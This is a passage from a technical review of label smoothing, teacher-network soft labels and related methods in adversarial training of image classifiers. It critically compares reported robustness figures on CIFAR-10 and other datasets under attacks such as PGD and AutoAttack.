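| Adversarial smoothing, $\alpha=0.4$ | 87.9% | 47.0% | 43.5% | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Adversarial training, 3-step PGD | 83.1% | 41.9% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

The smoothed network looks better than the adversarially trained one on clean images and under BIM. But when the budget quadruples from 0.05 to 0.2, the smoothed network's accuracy falls by only 3.5 points, while the adversarially trained network loses nearly all of its accuracy. The larger budget lets each pixel change by 51 levels, which is enough to alter a picture a great deal, so BIM was probably missing adversarial examples. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack found one for nearly every image, but they have no fixed budget, so their results don't measure the network's robustness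 at 0.05.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, adversarial smoothing raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 1.5% to 20.5%, while clean accuracy barely changed (88.6% to 88.9%). Goibert and Dohmatob concede in a footnote that they ran too few iterations of this attack on the ResNet and the SVHN network, and that more iterations "would have broken the models". They also left out adversarial training for the ResNet because it took too long, so the 20.5% has no useful baseline.

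### Adding noise and squeezing the logits

Shafahi and colleagues used much stronger smoothing, up to $\alpha=0.95$. With ten classes, this gives the true class a target of 0.145 and each wrong class 0.095. They also tested logit squeezing, which keeps hard labels and adds a penalty $\beta\|z\|_F$ to the loss, where $\|z\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared scores in the batch. The penalty pulls every score towards zero instead of setting a target for the gaps between scores.

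On MNIST, under PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 0.3, label smoothing alone gave 0% accuracy at every strength tested, and so did logit squeezing alone. Noise alone, with a standard deviation of 0.5, gave about 12%. Smoothing with $\alpha=0.2$ and the same noise gave 76.8%, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. The paper suggests that noise extends the effect of smoothing to images slightly off the training distribution, where adversarial examples lie.

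The CIFAR-10 comparison is between a wide 28-layer network and the published adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues. The noise standard deviation and the attack budget of 8 are both in pixel levels out of 255.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20, cross-entropy | PGD-20, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 87.25% | 45.84% | 46.90% |
| Smoothing, $\alpha=0.95$, noise 20 | 92.88% | 43.00% | 41.29% |
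| Smoothing, $\alpha=0.95$, noise 30 | 90.70% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Squeezing, $\beta=10$, noise 20 | 92.68% | 52.55% | 48.78% |
| Squeezing, $\beta=10$, noise 30 | 90.49% | 52.30% | 49.73% |

With smoothing and noise of 30, switching PGD to the margin loss lowers the network's accuracy by 13 points, from eight points above adversarial training to six points below it. Squeezing holds up better, and its clean accuracy is three to five points higher than adversarial training's.

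Squeezing lost its advantage under longer attacks. Shafahi and colleagues ran margin-loss PGD for more steps on the network in the last row, and its accuracy fell from 49.73% at 20 steps to 45.33% at 40, 42.36% at 100 and 40.94% at 1,000. They acknowledge that the network is less robust than the adversarially trained one under such attacks. Running PGD-20 with nine random restarts lowered accuracy much less, from 52.30% to 49.86% with the cross-entropy loss.

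Accuracy eventually reached zero in their test with very large budgets, which reassured them, but it was still 14.48% at 50/255 after 30 steps. Every network that Lamb and colleagues tested with 20-step PGD had 0% accuracy at that budget. PGD was therefore probably missing adversarial examples on the squeezed network at 8/255 too, and even 40.94% may be too high.

The transfer results look more favourable. A network trained with label smoothing and noise of 20 was 71% to 75% accurate on adversarial examples made using a public adversarially trained network, while Mądry and colleagues had reported 63% to 67% for their own network. However, Shafahi and colleagues copied some of the baseline's figures from the original paper, so the two networks weren't tested on the same adversarial images.

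On CIFAR-100, squeezing with noise of 20 scored 70.21% on clean images and 30.91% under PGD-20, compared with 67.94% and 17.08% for the adversarial training baseline. The baseline is weak because its training attack took only two steps. Lee and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has a somewhat deeper architecture, reached 25.17% under PGD-20. The squeezed network also lost 11 points between 7 and 200 attack steps, while the baseline lost fewer than four. Neither network has a margin-loss result.

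### From 75% to almost nothing

Fu and colleagues trained networks with label smoothing alone, without noise or adversarial examples, and tested them against a wider range of attacks. They chose $\alpha=0.9$ because it gave the highest accuracy under PGD. All networks in the table are wide 34-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Smoothing alone | Adversarial training |
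|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD-10 | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD-20 | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD-20, margin loss | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| MultiTargeted | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| Output-diversified initialisation | 0.15% | 49.13% |

Smoothing appears to beat adversarial training by more than 23 points under PGD-20, and its clean accuracy is eight points higher. But there is reason to doubt the robustness gain, because PGD-20 is less successful than PGD-10 and even than single-step FGSM. In these tests, PGD-20 also used steps half the size of PGD-10's, which would matter if PGD got stuck where the loss is flat.

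Auto-PGD starts with large steps and cuts the label-smoothed network's accuracy to 6.86%. MultiTargeted restarts the attack 18 times with a margin loss aimed at different wrong classes. Output-diversified initialisation spreads 20 starting points to make the network's outputs differ as much as possible, then runs margin-loss PGD from each, which fools the smoothed network on practically every image. The adversarially trained network's accuracy is at most about two percentage points lower under the strongest of these attacks than under PGD-20.

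Because margin-loss PGD from a single random start also failed, the scale of the scores can't be the full explanation. The successful attacks differ from it mainly in their step sizes, starting points and targets, which fits the idea of flat regions better. Fu and colleagues suggest that smoothing moves the decision boundaries further apart, but say they have not found the underlying reason. The 0.15% is evidence against their suggestion as an explanation of robustness, since boundaries must still lie within the budget around almost every image.

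The starting point also mattered when the original Carlini–Wagner attack was run on the smoothed network. With an $\ell_2$ budget, that network scored 37.83% when the search began at the test image and 8.49% when it began at an all-black image. The adversarially trained network scored 43.14% and 42.12%, respectively.

An attacker can defeat the smoothed network without access to its gradients. When Fu and colleagues made PGD examples on an ordinary network and transferred them, the smoothed network classified 8.15% correctly and the adversarially trained one 85.15%. They still recommend smoothing where a system needs a low level of defence quickly and with little computation. This is hard to justify, because anyone can train an ordinary network on similar images and use it for the attack. The smoothed network's clean accuracy is excellent, but ordinary training reached 95.44%.

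These results show that 20-step PGD is an inadequate test for any network trained with strong label smoothing. It remains unclear how robust the noisy networks of Shafahi and colleagues are, because noise changed the outcome so much on MNIST.

### Smoothing the labels of adversarial examples

In adversarial training, smoothing changes the label but leaves the PGD examples in the batch. Lee and colleagues ran this as a baseline for AVmixup, with everything else the same as in their ordinary adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 results give a direct measure of what the labels contribute:

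| True-class target | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (hard label) | 86.88% | 62.68% | 47.69% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
| 0.9 | 87.64% | 65.96% | 52.82% | 50.29% | 50.30% |
| 0.8 | 87.28% | 66.09% | 53.49% | 50.87% | 50.60% |

A label-smoothing target of 0.8 raised accuracy by 4.5 points under PGD-20 and by 3.3 points under CW-20, which is PGD with a margin loss. Most of the gain therefore remains when the attack's loss does not depend on the scale of the scores. Clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points with the same target and by 0.8 points with a target of 0.9.

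Label smoothing hardly improved accuracy under transfer attacks. Against examples made on the network trained with a target of 0.8, the hard-label network scored 65.70% and the 0.9 network scored 65.78%. Against examples made on the 0.9 network, the hard-label network scored 64.91% and the 0.8 network scored 64.83%. Transfer attacks are weak and could miss a real difference, but these results leave open the possibility that smoothing partly made the white-box attacks less effective.

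On the other datasets, smoothing with a target of 0.8 gave these changes:

| Data | Clean, hard label | Clean, 0.8 | PGD-20, hard label | PGD-20, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.29% | 62.10% | 25.17% | 28.81% |
| SVHN | 92.40% | 92.15% | 58.22% | 59.75% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 41.67% | 42.89% | 13.14% | 15.43% |

Lee and colleagues report no margin-loss results for label smoothing on these datasets, so the gains of 1.5 to 3.6 points may be overstated. Smoothing changed clean accuracy by about a point or less, far short of the recovery they reported for AVmixup.

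### Smoothing strength under AutoAttack

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, studied how much of the progress in adversarial training came from overlooked settings. They varied settings one at a time, including the smoothing strength, and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10. On CIFAR-10, they also tested with AutoAttack and RayS, a black-box attack that needs no gradients.

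| Network | Smoothing | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD-10 | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0 | 82.52% | 48.51% | 53.58% | 53.34% |
| | 0.1 | 82.69% | 48.76% | 54.04% | 53.71% |
| | 0.2 | 82.73% | 49.20% | 54.22% | 53.66% |
| | 0.3 | 82.51% | 49.24% | 54.34% | 53.59% |
| | 0.4 | 82.39% | 48.83% | 54.13% | 53.40% |
| Wide 34-10 | 0 | 86.07% | 52.19% | 56.60% | 60.07% |
| | 0.1 | 85.96% | 52.74% | 56.88% | 59.99% |
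| | 0.2 | 86.09% | 53.00% | 57.31% | 60.28% |
| | 0.3 | 85.99% | 52.70% | 57.55% | 61.00% |
| | 0.4 | 86.19% | 52.71% | 57.63% | 60.64% |

Every smoothed network did better than its hard-label baseline under AutoAttack. The best setting gained 0.7 points on ResNet-18 and 0.8 on the wide network, and the average gains over the four settings were 0.5 and 0.6. Clean accuracy changed by at most about 0.2 points. AutoAttack includes a loss that cancels the scale of the scores and an attack that uses no gradients, so small gaps between scores alone can't explain the gain. On the wide network, however, accuracy under PGD-10 kept rising up to a smoothing strength of 0.4, while accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 0.2, so choosing the strength by PGD-10 accuracy would give too much smoothing.

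This gain is much smaller than the one Lee and colleagues measured, probably because of when each group stopped training. Pang and colleagues list the settings of many earlier papers and record no early stopping for Lee and colleagues, whose hard-label network had begun to lose robustness halfway through training. If smoothing slows robust overfitting, it will look much better against a baseline that has already overfitted than against one stopped at its best checkpoint. The two groups also used different weight decay, which penalises large weights. Pang and colleagues found that a slight change in weight decay can change robust accuracy by more than seven points.

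It also makes sense that smoothing does little once adversarial examples are in the batch. A network that still misclassifies many of them incurs a high cross-entropy loss if it is confident, so adversarial training already keeps the score gaps small. Smoothing the targets then changes much less than it would in ordinary training.

In the same study, Pang and colleagues found that a batch normalisation setting affected clean accuracy more than label smoothing did. While PGD generates the training examples, batch normalisation can use either the current batch's statistics or its running averages. Using running averages raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on six architectures and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points.

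### Extra images with uncertain labels

Smoothing should be most useful when some labels are wrong, because it stops the network from fitting them with full confidence. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, could test this because they added 500,000 images from outside CIFAR-10 that an ordinary classifier had labelled, with some mistakes. PGD used the hard label to attack every image, and only the training loss used the smoothed one.

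They tested a wide 28-layer network under two forms of Auto-PGD and the MultiTargeted attack. When they smoothed only the labels of the extra images, robust accuracy fell at every strength:

| Smoothing of the extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 0.01 | 91.02% | 57.97% |
| 0.02 | 91.35% | 57.98% |
| 0.05 | 91.08% | 57.65% |
| 0.1 | 91.20% | 57.72% |
| 0.2 | 90.83% | 58.10% |

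The drops are small, between 0.3 and 0.8 points, and don't grow steadily with the amount of smoothing. The baseline is an average of ten runs with a spread of 0.25 points. Each of the other rows is the better of two runs, chosen on a validation set. This choice should slightly favour smoothing, so the consistent drop is probably real. Uniform smoothing may match the errors poorly, since it adds as much doubt to the label of an obvious truck as to that of a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog.

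Smoothing the original CIFAR-10 labels had no consistent effect on robust accuracy. Without extra images, robust accuracy ranged from 50.26% to 51.25%, compared with 50.80% for hard labels. With extra images that kept their hard labels, it ranged from 58.34% to 58.89%, compared with 58.41%. The largest gain was about half a point, slightly less than the largest in Pang and colleagues' AutoAttack tests, and some smoothing strengths reduced robustness. Gowal and colleagues' strongest networks combined TRADES, weight averaging, a larger architecture and a different activation function, but not label smoothing.

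## Soft labels taken from model predictions

Several research groups have replaced uniformly smoothed labels with soft labels built from a trained network's predictions, because these differ from image to image. On CIFAR-10, the better versions raised clean accuracy by roughly one to two points and accuracy under AutoAttack by roughly two to three, compared with adversarial training stopped at its best checkpoint.

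### Does an adversarial example deserve its original label?

In adversarial training, the attacked copy of a cat picture keeps the label "cat" with full confidence. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this label is often wrong. They start from the true label distribution $P(Y|x)$, which gives the probability of each class for an image. A blurred animal might be 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog. Their argument has four steps:

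1. Annotators label the clean images without error, so the assigned labels follow the true distribution.
2. The attack makes the true class less likely, which shifts the true distribution.
3. Training copies the old label, so the assigned distribution stays where it was.
4. Apart from sampling error, the share of wrong labels is at least the average distance between the two distributions.

The distance between the two label distributions is the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If attacks change the label probabilities from 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog to 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, the distance is 0.1, and at least about 10% of the labels on such images are wrong. A large network eventually memorises the wrong labels, and its robust test accuracy falls.

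Some of the evidence is good. Dong, Liu and Shang generated adversarial examples once and trained a new network on this fixed set with ordinary training. The network clearly overfitted at a budget of 16/255, so an attack that changes during training can't be the only cause. Training on images with Gaussian noise caused no overfitting, even when the noise was strong enough to give a similar test error. In very long runs of adversarial training, robust test error rose and then fell after about 1,000 epochs, a pattern that researchers had previously seen in ordinary training with many wrong labels.

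*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar view through different experiments. When the training images were given completely random labels, TRADES still fitted nearly all of the adversarial examples, which shows that the networks have the capacity to memorise. Plain adversarial training failed to converge on random labels, but it succeeded when training began with the clean loss and gradually shifted the weight to the adversarial loss. The paper also trained two networks from different random starts and ranked the training images by adversarial loss. The rank correlation was 0.85, which means that the two networks ranked about 92% of image pairs in the same order. Which images are hard is therefore a property of the dataset, although a hard image isn't necessarily mislabelled.

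### Can a network stand in for the true distribution?

Step 2 is the doubtful one. A person shown a CIFAR-10 picture with changes of up to 8/255 would usually give it the same label as before. Dong, Liu and Shang first assume that the attacker uses an ideal classifier whose output is the true distribution. Their lower bound on the shift is then

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\big(1-P(y|x)\big)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M$$

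where $L$ limits the slope of the true-class probability, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are its smallest and largest curvatures near the image. For an unambiguous picture $P(y|x)=1$, so the first term disappears and the bound is negative. The theorem guarantees noise only where the clean image was already ambiguous.

A real attacker uses a trained network, so Dong, Liu and Shang need its probabilities $p_\theta$ to be close to the true ones. They prove that, for a share of the images that $\kappa\ge1$ controls, the distance is at most

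$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa N_c K}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}+\Big(\big(\tfrac32-\tfrac1K\big)L_\theta+L\Big)\rho\epsilon$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $N$ is the number of training images, $K$ the number of classes, $N_c$ the number of balls of radius $\rho\epsilon$ that it takes to cover all the images, and $L_\theta$ the network's own slope limit.

This bound is useless at the scale of the attack. With $\rho=1$ and the usual budget, two images fit in the same ball only if none of their 3,072 values differs by more than 16 levels. Hardly any two images are that similar, so $N_c$ is close to $N$. With ten classes and 95% confidence, the first term alone is then at least about 4.3, which is already above 1, the maximum total variation. Larger balls shrink the first term but increase the second in proportion to their radius.

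The problem matters most on adversarial examples, where networks make their worst mistakes. Suppose an attack lowers the network's probability for "cat" from 0.95 to 0.45, while the true probability stays at 0.95. The prediction has changed by 0.5, and the network's error has grown by the same amount. Dong, Liu and Shang subtract the error from the change, which leaves zero, so there is no evidence that the true distribution shifted. They concede that the approximation may be inaccurate without careful regularisation, and that calibration improves it only on average, not for each image.

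So the proofs don't establish label noise in CIFAR-10. The hypothesis still fits the observation that robust overfitting weakens at small perturbation budgets and on images that networks classify confidently, though such images are also easier. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) adopts the same premise. A prediction that doesn't match the true distribution can still be a useful label if it is better than a hard label.

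### Labels from a teacher network

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, on the predictions of another, the teacher. In the version of Dong, Liu and Shang, both have the same architecture:

1. Train the teacher with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Attack the student to get an adversarial example $x'$, and compute the teacher's scores $z$ on it.
3. Divide the scores by a temperature $T$ and convert them to probabilities.
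4. Mix those probabilities with the hard label $y$, and train the student on the result.

The label and the loss are

$$q_k(x';T)=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},\qquad \tilde y=\lambda\,q(x';T)+(1-\lambda)\,y,\qquad L=-\sum_k \tilde y_k\log p_{\theta,k}(x')$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the teacher's probabilities, and $\lambda$ is the teacher's share of the label. For example, the teacher might give an attacked cat picture scores of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for each of the other eight classes. Dong, Liu and Shang used $T=1.47$ and $\lambda=0.8$ on CIFAR-10.

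| Label | Cat | Dog | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, $T=1$ | 0.660 | 0.243 | 0.012 |
| Teacher, $T=1.47$ | 0.492 | 0.249 | 0.032 |
| Teacher, $T=1.47$, mixed with $\lambda=0.8$ | 0.594 | 0.199 | 0.026 |
| Uniform smoothing with the same target for cat | 0.594 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The last two labels give "cat" the same probability. The teacher's label makes "dog" nearly eight times as likely as "truck", while uniform smoothing makes them equally likely. The teacher's label would also be softer for an unclear picture than for a clear one.

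To choose $T$ and $\lambda$, Dong, Liu and Shang attack a validation set and minimise the cross-entropy of the mixed prediction. In this mixture they replace the correct hard label with the predictions of a network that has overfitted to the training set, because with the correct label $\lambda=0$ would always be optimal. Their theorems give less support than they appear to. One theorem guarantees a temperature at which the teacher's prediction is at least as close to the true distribution as it was before scaling, but $T=1$ satisfies that trivially. The proof instead compares the scaled prediction with the hard label, a more useful comparison, but covers only examples that the teacher classifies correctly.

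An earlier paper, *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Tianlong Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), uses two teachers, one trained adversarially and one on clean images. It also averages the student's weights over the later part of training, much as Rebuffi and colleagues did with mixup and CutMix. The paper reports gains of 3.72 to 6.68 points in clean accuracy and 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy across several datasets and attacks.

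### Labels from the network's own history

Training a teacher first adds a whole adversarial training run, or more with two teachers. Temporal ensembling avoids this by keeping a running average of the network's own predictions for each training image. Dong, Xu and colleagues update the average $\mathbf p_i$ once per epoch from the clean image, and penalise predictions on the adversarial example that stray from it:

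$$\mathbf p_i\leftarrow 0.9\,\mathbf p_i+0.1\,p_\theta(x_i),\qquad L=\mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(x_i'),y_i\big)+w\,\big\|p_\theta(x_i')-\hat{\mathbf p}_i\big\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf p}_i$ is the average rescaled to sum to 1. The weight $w$ rises to 30 during training. According to *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022), the penalty starts near the first learning-rate cut, which is about when robust overfitting begins.

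The loss still includes the hard label, but at full strength the penalty mostly overrides it. If the hard label is cat and the running average is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, a prediction of 0.95 and 0.05 has a cross-entropy of 0.05 but a penalty of 3.75. The total loss is lowest when the prediction for cat is about 0.71. The network can still become more confident over time, but only as fast as its running average does.

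Self-guided label refinement, which Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Soften to Defend*, puts a running average directly into the label. It also combines the predictions on the clean and the adversarial image:

$$\tilde p_t=\alpha\,\tilde p_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\big[\lambda\,p_\theta(x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_\theta(x')\big],\qquad \tilde y=r\,\tilde p_t+(1-r)\,y$$

Using soft labels taken from model predictions is also a form of mixing, but it mixes two outputs for one image and leaves the pixels unchanged. The amount of smoothing affects accuracy. At a temperature of 1, raising $r$ from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered clean accuracy from 83.5% to 69.1% and robust accuracy from 54.9% to 48.3%.

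The same test gives a rough idea of how noisy these experiments are. With $r=0$ the label is hard and the temperature has no effect, yet robust accuracy was 43.7%, 45.7% and 45.8% at three temperatures. Differences of a point or two between single runs may therefore be noise.

### Better checkpoints or less overfitting?

The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 with 18-layer residual networks. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy during training, and the final column shows the drop in AutoAttack accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last.

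| Study | Labels | Clean, best | Clean, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, Xu and colleagues | Hard | 83.75% | 84.82% | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 |
| | Uniform smoothing | 82.68% | 85.16% | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 |
| | Two teachers, averaged weights | 84.84% | 85.26% | 50.42% | 49.83% | 0.59 |
| | Temporal ensembling | 82.35% | 82.79% | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 |
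| Dong, Liu and Shang | Hard | 82.67% | 84.91% | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| | One teacher, $T=2$, $\lambda=0.5$ | 82.89% | 85.49% | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
| | One teacher, $T=1.47$, $\lambda=0.8$ | 84.26% | 84.47% | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |
| | Two teachers, averaged weights | 85.06% | 85.52% | 49.98% | 49.89% | 0.09 |
| Yu and colleagues | Hard | 80.7% | 82.4% | 47.7% | 40.2% | 7.5 |
| | Two teachers, averaged weights | 84.7% | 85.4% | 49.3% | 49.4% | −0.1 |
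| | Self-guided refinement | 82.9% | 83.0% | 51.2% | 50.2% | 1.0 |

At the last checkpoint, temporal ensembling is 7.8 points more robust than hard labels. At the best checkpoint it is 2.9 points ahead, so the other 4.9 points come from avoiding overfitting, which early stopping would also have done. Avoiding overfitting accounts for 63% to 83% of the last-checkpoint gain for every method here that uses model predictions. Uniform smoothing is 1.3 points more robust than hard labels at the best checkpoint, but its robustness still falls 4.6 points by the last.

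The clean accuracies differ more. Temporal ensembling lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points at the best checkpoint and 2.0 at the last. On SVHN, however, it raised the best checkpoint from 89.00% to 90.09% on clean images and from 46.61% to 51.44% under AutoAttack. The two-teacher method improved both clean and robust accuracy in all three studies. Its clean gain on CIFAR-10 ranges from 1.1 to 4.0 points, largely because the baselines differ. Yu and colleagues have the weakest baseline, at 80.7%. Self-guided refinement reached 2.2 points more than that, but still less than the 83.75% that Dong, Xu and colleagues got with hard labels, so it may not raise clean accuracy.

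With hard labels, clean accuracy keeps rising after robustness peaks and begins to fall, so early stopping loses some clean accuracy. A network that doesn't overfit can train to the end and keep that gain. In the tests of Dong, Liu and Shang, the last checkpoint from two-teacher training had 85.52% clean and 49.89% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 82.67% and 47.35% for hard labels with early stopping.

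The labels' contribution to this is harder to determine because the two-teacher method adds a second teacher and weight averaging together, and no row in the table separates their effects. When Dong, Liu and Shang changed only the averaging settings, the best checkpoint's accuracy fell to 84.04% on clean images and 49.00% under AutoAttack.

Their single-teacher method gives clearer evidence because it doesn't average weights. With the fitted temperature and share, it raised accuracy by 1.6 points on clean images and 1.7 under AutoAttack. On a wide 34-layer network, clean accuracy rose from 86.57% to 87.69% and AutoAttack accuracy from 52.29% to 54.17%. Gains were similar on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rose from 57.33% to 58.80% and AutoAttack accuracy from 24.79% to 26.36%. On Tiny ImageNet, only robustness improved.

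With TRADES on CIFAR-10, the same labels raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.25 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.35 points. This fits the label-noise hypothesis rather well, because the robustness term in TRADES doesn't use the hard label.

Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the single-teacher gains, because robust accuracy also rose by 1.8 points under Square Attack and 2.0 under RayS, neither of which uses gradients. The gain from self-guided refinement depends more on the attack. Yu and colleagues emphasise a robust accuracy of 56.4% under PGD-20, a gain of 5.7 points, but the gain under AutoAttack is 3.5 points.

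### Features that several classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't require wrong labels. Cars and trucks both have wheels. A network that detects a wheel can rule out birds, cats and frogs, but the wheel also raises the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. A hard label penalises any probability on "truck". Early in training, the loss is large and using wheels still reduces it. Later, according to this hypothesis, the network can only reduce the loss further by relying on features unique to cars, which makes it less robust. A soft label that leaves some probability on "truck" weakens this pressure, even if the picture is clearly a car.

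To measure shared features, Wei and colleagues split each class score into the contributions of the network's final features. They average these contributions over the attacked test images of a class, then compute the cosine similarity for each pair of classes. The sum of the positive similarities is the class attribution similarity (CAS).

| Training budget | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best | CAS, last | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
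|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

With ten classes, the sum covers 90 ordered pairs, so the average similarity per pair at 8/255 drops from about 0.28 to 0.10 as the network overfits. With distillation, CAS and robust accuracy both stay roughly level between the best and last checkpoints. Wei and colleagues also found the drop with hard labels on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with a vision transformer.

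The correlation is consistent, but CAS may partly measure the labels. The contributions in each vector add up to the class score, apart from any offset. A teacher's label that assigns some probability to "truck" on car pictures could therefore make the two classes' vectors more similar, whether or not shared features cause the robustness. Wei and colleagues also compare heat maps of the image regions the network uses, but they chose pictures that the best checkpoint classifies correctly under attack and the last checkpoint misclassifies. They acknowledge that many features are not as clear to a person.

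Their mathematical model has three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, with weight $w_1$, and each pair of classes shares one, with weight $w_2$. The features have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. Adversarial training with hard labels gives

$$w_1=\frac{\mu-2\epsilon}{\lambda},\qquad w_2=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\mu-2\epsilon-\sigma/\sqrt\pi}{\lambda}\Big)$$

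for budgets below $\mu/2$. The shared features drop out first as the budget grows. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, that happens at $\epsilon\approx0.36$. Smoothing the labels with strength 0.1 moves the threshold to about 0.41, so at a budget of 0.4 the network uses shared features only if the labels are soft. Wei and colleagues also prove that raising $w_2$ from 0 towards $w_1$ makes the correct class more likely to beat any given wrong class under attack.

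The model has neither a finite training set nor training time, so it doesn't reproduce robust overfitting. The network drops shared features because the loss rewards a large average margin rather than a low error rate. The model also treats the two wrong classes symmetrically, and Wei and colleagues use this symmetry to replace distillation with uniform smoothing. The model therefore can't explain why a teacher's labels work better than uniform ones, since a teacher's main advantage is that it can give "truck" a higher probability than "frog" for a picture of a car.

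## Published models re-tested under stronger attacks

Most of the robust accuracies given so far come either from the group that proposed a scheme or from another group that retrained it. If a retrained network does badly, the retraining may be at fault. Attacking the original group's published network removes that doubt. Croce and Hein did this on a large scale, including for three defences that combine unusual image perturbations with softened labels: feature scattering, bilateral adversarial training and adversarial interpolation training. All three were far less robust than reported.

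### One attack for every network

Croce and Hein collected more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They used the original weights where they could get them and otherwise retrained the network with the released code. They ran AutoAttack with identical settings on the 49 networks whose output for a given image never changes. They used the whole test set for every dataset except ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images. Some of the original papers had tested only a subset.

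AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 networks. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining network, the original group had already run a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result with much less computation.

The sample may not be representative, because some researchers did not reply or could not supply a model. This matters little here because the feature scattering, bilateral and adversarial interpolation networks were all publicly available to download.

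### Feature scattering

PGD normally perturbs each image separately to raise the loss on its label. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, instead perturb a whole batch together and ignore the labels while doing so. They take the network's output just before the softmax as an image's feature vector, and measure the distance between a clean batch and its perturbed version by the cheapest way to match the two sets of vectors:

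$$D=\min_T\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,\big(1-\cos(f_i,f'_j)\big)$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector of clean image $i$, $f'_j$ is the vector of perturbed image $j$, and $T_{ij}$ is how much of $i$ the matching assigns to $j$. The attack takes one gradient step to increase $D$.

If a perturbation swapped the features of the cat and truck pictures, both images' features would move a long way, but $D$ would be close to zero because the closest matching would pair the perturbed cat with the clean truck and the perturbed truck with the clean cat. To raise $D$, the attack has to move the features away from those of the whole clean batch.

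The network then trains on the perturbed images. Zhang and Wang also smooth the labels by 0.5, which leaves the true class with a target of roughly one half. They mention this only in the implementation details, not in the printed algorithm.

The wide network trained with feature scattering scored 90.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 70.5% under PGD-20 and 60.6% under 100 steps of PGD with a margin loss. The adversarially trained baseline scored 85.7%, 44.9% and 45.4% on the same tests. These experiments already gave reasons for doubt. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 46.2% when the attack used cross-entropy but 30.6% when it used the margin loss. With random perturbations in place of feature scattering and no other changes, the network still scored 29.9% under PGD-20, compared with 0% for an ordinary network, so some of the apparent robustness did not depend on feature scattering.

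### Bilateral adversarial training and adversarial interpolation

The same two researchers had earlier proposed perturbing both the image and the label. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, start at a random point within the budget and take one step towards the "most confusing" class, the wrong class with the highest probability. They then take a total probability of $\epsilon_y$ from the true class and give each wrong class $k$ the share

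$$y'_k=\frac{\epsilon_y}{K-1}\cdot\frac{v_k-v_{\text{MC}}+\gamma}{\bar v-v_{\text{MC}}+\gamma},\qquad v_k=-\log p_k$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $v_{\text{MC}}$ is the value for the most confusing class, $\bar v$ is the average over the wrong classes and $\gamma$ is a small constant such as 0.01. On CIFAR-10, they choose $\epsilon_y$ so that the true class's target is nine times the largest wrong-class target.

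If the network gives a cat picture a probability of 0.902 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.001 for each of the other eight classes, the label becomes 0.529 cat, 0.0001 dog and 0.059 for each of the others. This raises the loss because it puts weight on classes to which the network assigns low probability. A teacher network's label would do the reverse, giving "dog" more weight than "truck". If the network assigns equal probability to all the wrong classes, the formula reduces to uniform label smoothing, with a target of 0.5 for the true class.

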